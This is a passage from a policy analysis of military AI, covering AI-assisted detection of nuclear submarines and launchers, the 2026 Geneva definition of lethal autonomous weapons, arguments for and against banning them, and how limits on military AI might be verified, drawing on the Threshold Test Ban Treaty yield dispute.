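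6. So the defender cannot count on being able to retaliate.

#### Sensing and data fusion

Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in the 1980s the United States could detect and follow almost all Soviet missile submarines. Those submarines were comparatively noisy. He proposes using radar to look for submarines' wakes and satellites to measure reflected laser light. He says the laser method can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather.

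Detecting a submarine with reflected light is difficult because the light has to travel down and back, which is 400 metres for a submarine at a depth of 200. If the water absorbs half the light every 20 metres, only about a millionth remains, before counting what scatters or misses the sensor, and a submarine can go deeper. AI can help pick a faint signal out of noisy data, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. In 1985 American agencies saw no realistic possibility that the Soviet Union could reliably monitor American missile submarines in the open ocean in the 1990s. Owen Coté, a submarine specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2019 that people who spoke of transparent oceans still underestimated how quiet American submarines are.

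Radar makes mobile launchers easier to detect because it works through cloud and darkness. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons had already made such forces much more vulnerable. Sceptics can point to the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks and the US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm that they had destroyed one. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, so the example is better evidence of how hard the task is than of what is possible now.

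AI could help most by combining sensors. Suppose 10 submarines are hiding in 10 million square kilometres of ocean. A sensor that detects nine of them but also wrongly flags one empty square kilometre in 10,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If a second sensor is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, requiring both to agree cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 and the expected number of submarines found from nine to about eight. In practice the mistakes will often be related, since the same waves or whales may cause errors in both sensors.

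#### Tracking and striking

A single detection soon loses its value. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres after one hour, and about 45,000 after twelve. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would need underwater drones, in addition to satellites, to follow each submarine. Many drones would have to keep up for weeks without losing contact or being noticed.

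The attacker also has to destroy every target at once. With five submarines at sea and a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all five is about 59%, and a single survivor could fire dozens of warheads. Pimpale proposes missile defence as the solution, but he calls present systems grossly inadequate. He says the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of success. His scheme would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

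He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, because most mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. That is probably right, but the attacker would already know where most of the targets are, so the plan would depend less on AI that finds hidden launchers and more on cheap interceptors and on tracking the few submarines at sea.

#### Countermeasures

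A defender can dig tunnels, build decoys, send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers when tension rises. Pimpale accepts that some of these measures are quick, but argues that a country with a large lead in AI could counter them faster than the defender could adapt. He also concedes that research eventually has to wait for physical experiments, however good the AI is. This works against the attacker, who would have to build and test an enormous system, while the defender can get some protection from simple measures such as canvas shelters. He estimates that a country would need two to five years after reaching a sufficient lead to gain the capability, long enough for a rival to notice the launches.

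The sensing and fusion premises are plausible for some mobile launchers, especially those of a small country with few roads. For submarines, they still depend on sensors and drone fleets that nobody has shown to work at the necessary scale. The conclusion requires success against both, so the public evidence does not support it for the forces of a major nuclear power.

#### Reactions before the claim is proved

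Nuclear planners may act before anyone has proved that AI can make submarines easier to find. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), illustrates why with a thought experiment. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a century's worth of progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. This is not a forecast, and ten times as much research might extend detection range by much less than ten times. None of the national security experts interviewed for the paper felt confident about predicting the future. But a navy orders submarines decades before it retires them, so it has to guess how well future sensors will detect them.

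Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably locate launchers or submarines could make a country doubt its ability to retaliate and give it more reason to strike first. Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven, also sees possible benefits, such as better early warning. Pimpale adds that worried governments may rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack.

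The window of vulnerability is a precedent for reacting to a danger that had not yet arrived. An exaggerated estimate of the Soviet threat helped justify the MX and the accurate Trident II submarine missile, which posed a real threat to Soviet silos. American accuracy improved faster than Soviet accuracy, as the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* points out, so Soviet planners soon had better grounds for worrying about their silos than American planners ever had.

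Some precautions are much safer than others if the claim about AI turns out to be wrong. A navy that varies its patrol routes or buys decoys will have wasted some money, whereas a government that adopts launch on warning will have made it more likely that a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

The most useful lesson for military AI comes from Bunn and Tsipis, who pointed out that random errors average out over 2,000 warheads but an error common to all of them does not. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that each work 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, it is practically impossible for more than 200 to fail at once. But if they run the same software and the enemy finds a paint pattern that fools it, all 1,000 may fail on the same day. A planner who multiplies the number of drones by their average success rate will miss this risk.

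Eden's history also applies to military AI, because armies are likely to plan around what their testers already know how to measure. An army with good data on how often software recognises vehicles, but none on how often tired officers accept its mistakes, may leave the officers' lapses out of its plans and so, in effect, assume that they catch every error.

The comparison between nuclear forces and military AI fails because AI is harder to count. American intelligence knew quite precisely how many missiles the Soviet Union had, because each needed a silo that satellites could photograph. But a military can copy software onto a thousand machines without building anything visible, and two drones that look identical may have very different abilities.

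The comparison with missiles also fails because targeting software is harder to observe. A missile test crosses thousands of kilometres of open sky, where a rival can watch it, so the CIA and the DIA could at least base their competing assessments on the same flights. Developers can test targeting software indoors. Without a formula like the one for silos, even an accurate test score from a rival's laboratory would be hard to convert into a number of weapons.

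The speed at which software can change makes this problem worse. The CIA took about eight years to correct its estimate for the SS-19, and the correction was still useful because the missile had not changed much. A rival can replace the software in its drones overnight, so an estimate may be out of date before anyone finds the mistake. But the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones needed to threaten a nuclear force would still take years to build, which leaves more time to correct an estimate.

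## Capability claims in the definition of autonomous weapons

Governments that want to restrict autonomous weapons first have to define them, and most definitions describe what a weapon can do. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it understands its commander's intentions, a ban may cover nothing that any army owns. If it counts whenever it fires at something its sensors detect, the ban covers sea mines and air-defence guns that navies have used for decades. A government can therefore support a ban that restricts none of its own weapons, or block one by insisting on a definition too broad for any navy to accept.

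### Three test cases

Three systems show how much the choice of definition matters.

The first is a ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, in service since 1980. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires without a further order. The crew can stop it but has little time to do so, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds.

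The second is a loitering munition that finds targets by matching images. An operator might give it pictures of a type of tank and an area to search, and it would dive on the first match without further human approval.

The third is a decision-support system that recommends targets for a person to approve within seconds. One of Abraham's sources on Lavender said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

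### Four definitions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The version of 25 January 2023, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) uses, defines an operator as a person. The definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as did an older wording that the Future of Life Institute quotes. A separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, covers those "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A munition that can select and engage targets on its own, but whose owner intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected, arguably fits both categories.

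China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used these characteristics to describe the "unacceptable" weapons it thought states should ban. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off and that attacked indiscriminately.

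British military doctrine from 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Britain also said that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. The definition made that promise easy to keep because it covered only systems with this level of understanding. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. When another Lords committee asked for a new one in 2023, the government declined to adopt any.

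In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some mines count as autonomous weapons under this definition.

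| Definition | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Munition that searches for tanks | Software with approval in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, unless it also meets all five conditions | Not covered |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable, if it can plan from a commander's intent |
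| ICRC, 2021 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The British entry for decision-support software is odd because, as the technology improves, the 2017 definition would cover planning software before it covered the gun. The definition requires a system to understand a commander's intent. No machine could do that in 2017, but a frontier model that turns a written order into a plan now arguably comes close. A person's approval would not take such a system outside the definition, because the doctrine allowed for human oversight. A definition that applied to no existing system when it was written can therefore come to apply to some later.

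How much a definition restricts also depends on the rule attached to it. The American definition is broad, but the directive does not ban the weapons it covers. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials, though it exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack from the review. The ICRC likewise combines a broad definition with narrower bans. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not objects such as houses that become targets only because of how someone uses them. Under these proposals, a navy could keep its gun for shooting down missiles.

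### The definition adopted in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted a shared description of these weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing someone in the process, without a human operator intervening.

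#### Capability or purpose

Before the group adopted the text by consensus, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated how the group understood these words. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" and that its design purpose and primary function were irrelevant. He also said that the group had discussed wording based on purpose and function but left it out.

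Defining autonomous weapons by capability rather than purpose makes capability assessments more important. If the definition depended on purpose, a manufacturer could exclude its drone by advertising it as a tool for attacking targets that a person has chosen. A capability test requires someone to find out what the drone's software can do without instructions from the operator. The manufacturer knows this best, and a software update may change it.

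#### When a person has chosen the target

The group also had to decide how to treat fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. It excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, Norway said that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, but that three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not, and neither is the general category of enemy vehicles. In a later statement, the chair agreed about categories, so the munition would be a lethal autonomous weapon when searching for any tank of a given type, but not when sent after that convoy.

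In the United Nations transcript for 31 August, Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. The operator's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies. A lorry that an operator selects as a target at noon could be 40 kilometres away an hour later, or parked outside a clinic. Brazil and others therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if a person had also decided the moment or circumstances of the attack.

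China objected that armies had used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance when such a weapon will go off. It thought a timing condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the definition. Israel thought the essential question was who chose the target, and Singapore pointed out that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them. Singapore is right, but Ireland's worry remains, because a time limit on the flight would restrict how far the circumstances can change.

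#### Whether the weapon has to kill

Israel, Greece and South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones, and Panama argued that the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death. The group settled on a definition that requires a weapon to be able to cause loss of life, but does not exclude it when it is used in a way that kills nobody.

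The ship's gun probably meets this test even though its usual targets are missiles. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely, but the gun could have killed them.

#### Software that a person approves

The decision-support system is the hardest of the three cases. If nothing can fire until an officer approves, a human has intervened, whether the officer considers the decision for 20 seconds or two days. An army could therefore keep a system outside the definition by adding an approval button, even if officers press it with little thought.

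The definition could also cover more than governments expect. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text covers components "operating together". The chair said the new wording meant the same thing. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this because modern forces connect many sensors, computers and weapons in changing combinations. Read literally, the definition could cover targeting software that is capable of supplying data to a weapon that fires by itself, even if an officer approves every strike today. States might then have to review the software under Article 36 as part of a weapon. Sari notes that it is unclear whether the group intended this.

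### The argument from discrimination

Many supporters of a ban start from the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants:

1. Anyone who attacks must be able to tell civilians from combatants.
2. Machines cannot do this reliably.
3. They will not be able to do it in the foreseeable future.
4. So states should ban weapons that choose targets by themselves.

The first premise is settled law. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, supports the second with the example of a frightened mother running towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, while a machine might detect two armed figures and a third charging. Surrender is another difficult case, because a lawful target who raises his hands becomes a protected person. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut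 signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its pilot led him to Ukrainian lines. Software trained only to recognise Russian uniforms would have treated him as a target.

The second premise is strong for a crowded city but much weaker for the open sea, where few other things look like a missile approaching a warship. The premise therefore supports banning some uses better than it supports banning a whole class of weapons.

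The third premise is a forecast, and software has become much better at interpreting images since 2012. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes would have to accept them once they made few enough. Even if the forecast is right for now, it justifies only a ban that lasts until the weapons pass a test, not a permanent one.

Supporters of a ban reply that armies rarely give up weapons they have already bought, and that each government would evaluate its own weapons. This is a reasonable case for acting early, but it relies on how governments behave and would hold even if the weapons performed quite well.

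### The argument from precision

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the opposite forecast in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His argument, in the form that governments later took up, runs:

1. Soldiers make avoidable mistakes and commit crimes.
2. Machines could do better.
3. Armies would use the machines in ways that spare civilians.
4. So a ban would cost lives.

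Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

Arkin argued that a robot does not panic or want revenge, and that it can hold its fire in doubtful cases because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks unlawful ones. But the governor relies on recognition software to identify the people being targeted. If that software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will treat the farmer as a lawful target and let the attack proceed. A robot's lack of anger prevents some crimes but does not prevent this kind of error, so Arkin's forecast, like the argument for a ban, depends on how well machines can tell civilians from fighters.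 He accepted that machines had not yet met his standard, and in 2013 he preferred a moratorium to a ban.

The third premise deserves more attention. As with the long target lists in Gaza, a lower error rate can still lead to more mistakes in total if easier attacks lead an army to attack far more often.

Judging whether a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more deaths also requires comparing them with software that assists a person. A program that recognises civilians better than soldiers do could warn the soldier, and a ban would still allow this. The ban would lead to more deaths only where a person is too slow or cannot communicate with the weapon, as when an enemy jams a drone. These cases account for a small part of the benefits that advocates of autonomous weapons promise.

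The United States made a version of Arkin's case in a 2018 paper in Geneva on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. Russia did so in September 2026, when its delegate spoke of "big advantages" that could significantly reduce harm, according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. His statement included no figures.

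The two arguments use the same standard, the number of civilians killed, but differ over what machines will be able to do. A fair test comparing machines with soldiers could in principle change views on both sides, but only about the conditions tested.

### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Other critics would oppose some autonomous weapons even if they were more accurate than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not hold power over life and death. On this view, when software selects someone to kill, that person is treated as a pattern in data, and nobody considers whether he or she in particular should be killed.

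An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims individually either, so the dignity objection seems to condemn much of ordinary war. Defenders of the objection can answer that a human at least decided to fire at that place and time. The difficult case is one in which soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill five. Someone who holds to the objection has to accept the five extra deaths, much as some people reject torture even when it might save lives. That position is coherent, and no test result could refute it. The objection also applies only to weapons that target people, which is roughly where the ICRC draws its line, so it does not cover the ship's gun.

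The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that justice in war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths. If a weapon makes its own choices, he wrote, it is unfair to blame the programmer or commander, who neither made nor controlled those choices, and pointless to blame the machine.

One reply to Sparrow's objection is that a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it picks the wrong target once in a thousand attacks has accepted that risk and can be held responsible for it. This reply works only if the commander knows the error rate. Sparrow's objection does not depend on machines being inaccurate, but it is much stronger when they are unpredictable, so it depends more on capability than the objection from dignity does.

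The Geneva drafts state that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed this in *Box V* (2026). The wording rules out blaming the software, but a court would still have to find a person who was at fault.

### What the Geneva text requires of a weapon

The most detailed public draft is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Its main test is whether users can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the laws of war require, and it prohibits use when they cannot. It does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning. They should also test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that commanders understand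 what the weapons can and cannot do.

The draft sets no error rate or number of trials. Each state would judge its own weapons, so a government that believes Arkin's forecast and one that rejects it could both sign without changing what they do. Limits on area and duration are more useful because they reduce the harm a weapon can do even if the state has misjudged it.

The wording became weaker in the final week. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair said that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the revised text required only that the systems "can be understood". He also removed a paragraph under which, in the December draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" would have weakened existing obligations. Austria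 and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which are among the things an outsider would want to check a capability claim.

### Whose evidence the talks hear

The group's mandate called for legal, military and technological expertise. The documents and events listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, partly show who supplied it that year. Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association submitted working papers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, presented a study of military procurement with Canada's defence department. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran workshops in which delegates applied the law to imagined battles, and Stop Killer Robots held several events.

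No weapons manufacturer or military test agency appears on that list as an author or organiser. National delegations may have brought their own engineers and testers, but their technical evidence would then have been presented through governments that already had a position. This may be one reason the debate produced careful distinctions about convoys and number plates but no figures for how often any weapon recognises them.

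### The decision of 21 November 2026

The experts' group had met for 30 days over three years under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November, which had to decide what to do next.

Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would settle nothing. According to a Reuters report carried in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries favoured legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how people control such weapons.

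The conference works by consensus, so Russia could block an outcome by withholding agreement, without having to prove that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Supporters of a ban had no comparable power, because blocking the outcome would have left them with no process.

After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, governments gave the experts two years to develop rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be legally binding or optional. News organisations described the compromise differently. The News International's headline says that nations agreed to talks on new rules within two years, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that efforts to establish them "have run aground". A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing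 but could have been much worse".

The definition could also change. The chair called it a "working characterization", and the December draft expressly allowed for excluding certain types of system later. A navy that objects to the definition covering its defensive guns therefore has two more years to seek an exemption.

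## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

Even if governments agree on which weapons to restrict, each will want to verify that the others are complying. A government that says a limit "cannot be verified" is making a capability assessment of how well satellites, sensors and visiting experts can detect violations. That assessment can be wrong. Opponents can also block an agreement by calling these methods too weak, and supporters can hurry one along by overstating what the methods can detect.

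The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, calls verification political as well as technical, because how much checking a country needs depends on how much it values the treaty and fears cheating. A country could try to hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. An analyst who makes cautious assumptions about the monitors' abilities and generous ones about the cheater's can conclude that the monitors would fail to identify an explosion of 10 or 20 kilotons (a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). An analyst who makes the opposite assumptions can conclude that they would identify an explosion of even a fraction of a kiloton.

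### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon first proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

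Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, American officials and seismologists argued over whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

#### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists convert their size into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit means a wave ten times as large. They then use explosions of known yield to work out how magnitude depends on yield. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a formula for each country's main test site, where m is the magnitude and W the yield in kilotons:

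Nevada: m = 0.86 log₁₀ W + 3.87

East Kazakhstan: m = 0.77 log₁₀ W + 4.45

Suppose a Soviet test in Kazakhstan registers a magnitude of 6.1, close to that of the largest tests there after 1976. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ W = (6.1 − 3.87) / 0.86 ≈ 2.59, an estimated yield of about 392 kilotons, which is more than twice the limit. The Kazakhstan formula gives log₁₀ W = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.77 ≈ 2.14, or about 139 kilotons, which is within the limit.

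The formulas describe explosions below 150 kilotons, so the 392-kiloton figure is an extrapolation. But the error is just as large where both formulas apply. A magnitude of 5.7 corresponds to 134 kilotons in Nevada and 42 in Kazakhstan.

An explosion of a given size produces a weaker P wave in Nevada than in Kazakhstan, mainly because of the rock deep below the test sites. The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock under Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. In the 1970s American analysts estimated yields with a formula based on tests in Nevada and on French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is similar. They already had evidence that the formula could fail elsewhere. The United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island in 1965, and the formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

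#### The charges against the Soviet Union

From 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because its members wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit could look like violations.

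Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the government's correction at 0.2 magnitude units and argued that the right figure for the Kazakhstan site was 0.45. Their own Nevada formula, for large explosions, is log₁₀ W = 1.25m − 4.95. Applied to a magnitude of 6.1, it shows how much depends on the correction:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
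|---|---|
| None | 473 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government, 1977) | 266 kilotons |
| 0.35 (Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 130 kilotons |

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. The fact sheet describes the evidence on nuclear tests as "ambiguous" and states that the government had reached no definitive conclusion, but still lists a "likely violation" (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration repeated the charge for years.

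#### The seismologists' objections

Seismologists could check the correction without Soviet help. Explosions also produce waves that travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Yields calculated from these surface waves were much lower, and the travel times of P waves independently suggested a correction of about 0.45.

They also objected to how officials read single results. When several tests take place exactly at a limit, about half of the yield estimates will be slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it.

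The accusers also distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, making tests of around 300 kilotons appear legal. The timing made this suspicion understandable, but the Alaskan explosion and the first studies of the bias came before the treaty.

The seismologists also had a result they could not fully explain. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest Soviet tests since 1978. They thought the cause might be an error in the correction, unusual rock, or tests slightly over the limit.

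#### How officials used the uncertainty

Officials usually described American estimates of test yields as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to be at 150. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and was just as likely to measure 600 or more.

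Combining independent methods also reduces random error. If each of three methods is accurate to a factor of two, together they are accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Combining P-wave measurements does not reduce the geological bias, because they all share it. Removing it required calibrating the measurements by recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

The Reagan administration preferred a different tool, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield, to within a claimed factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would do as well after calibration at the test site. CORRTEX also needs advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless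 for policing a complete ban.

Some officials considered this an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits saw CORRTEX's "inherent limitations" as "virtues", because time spent on it would hold off a complete ban. The White House had rejected a proposal in Congress for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the administration told the House that such stations would serve "no practical purpose". It also complained that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims, although the stations would have helped to supply that data.

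This is good evidence that some people used "unverifiable" to delay a ban they opposed on other grounds. But van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed seismic stations near the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent confirmation of each other.

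#### The joint experiment and ratification

In 1988 the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August, according to the Reagan Library (1988), and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The Nevada test embarrassed the advocates of CORRTEX. Their equipment reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which looked like an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140, the planned yield. American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit. Both results were within CORRTEX's stated uncertainty, and the seismologists had wanted the same allowance for measurement error applied to Soviet tests.

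Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic waves alone to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, very close to the on-site measurements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reported that calibration and better analysis had lowered American estimates of past Soviet yields. The committee ruled out any major violation but could not tell whether the Soviet Union had fully complied or slightly exceeded the limit a few times.

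New rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in June 1990, allowed on-site measurement of nuclear tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The committee judged that a large violation would now take a long, costly and risky effort. Hiding a 300-kiloton test, for example, would require a cavity costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and ratification followed on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017).

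### Which of these conditions AI meets

The United States and the Soviet Union could end their technical dispute because both were measuring the same physical quantity, the energy of an explosion, and had more than one way to measure it. They exchanged calibration data, and their experts could check each other's work in person. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the experiment as the first chance for the two countries' weapons scientists to work together. But the evidence for the correction was nearly twenty years old by 1990. Ending the dispute also required a Soviet government willing to open its test site and an American government willing to settle.

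Military AI has no standard measure of capability comparable to the kiloton for nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast verifying limits on military AI with verifying the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Two identical drones running different software have no such physical difference to measure. Researchers are trying to infer a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

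Calibrating the measurements is more achievable. Each country could run a declared program on its own computers or drones while the other used agreed measurements to try to work out what the program was doing. Comparing those conclusions with the declared program would show how far to trust the measurements.

AI also has a large community of experts who read the same papers and can test one another's public models. Fujimoto and Benz want these researchers to take a leading role in arms control because existing arms control specialists are unprepared for AI. Secrecy is the obstacle, since people who know how a military system fails are usually not allowed to discuss it with a rival.

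### What inspectors could observe

#### Chips and computing sites

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. At about a kilowatt each, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would have to show that the snapshots came from a permitted training run, and inspectors could check a sample of the chips. If one chip in a hundred had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that had. Sampling fails if the owner keeps the offending chips off the list inspectors draw from.

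*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large computing sites, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attacker.

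These methods suit limits on training or running very large models, but they are of little use for verifying limits on autonomous drones, whose recognition software can run on a chip that draws a few tens of watts.

#### Weapons in trials

Inspectors could test a drone by cutting its link to the operator partway through a flight against dummy targets. If it still chooses and attacks a target, it can do so without a person. If it turns back, the inspectors have learned only how that drone behaves with the software installed that day, because the owner could have removed the autonomous mode before the test and could restore it afterward.

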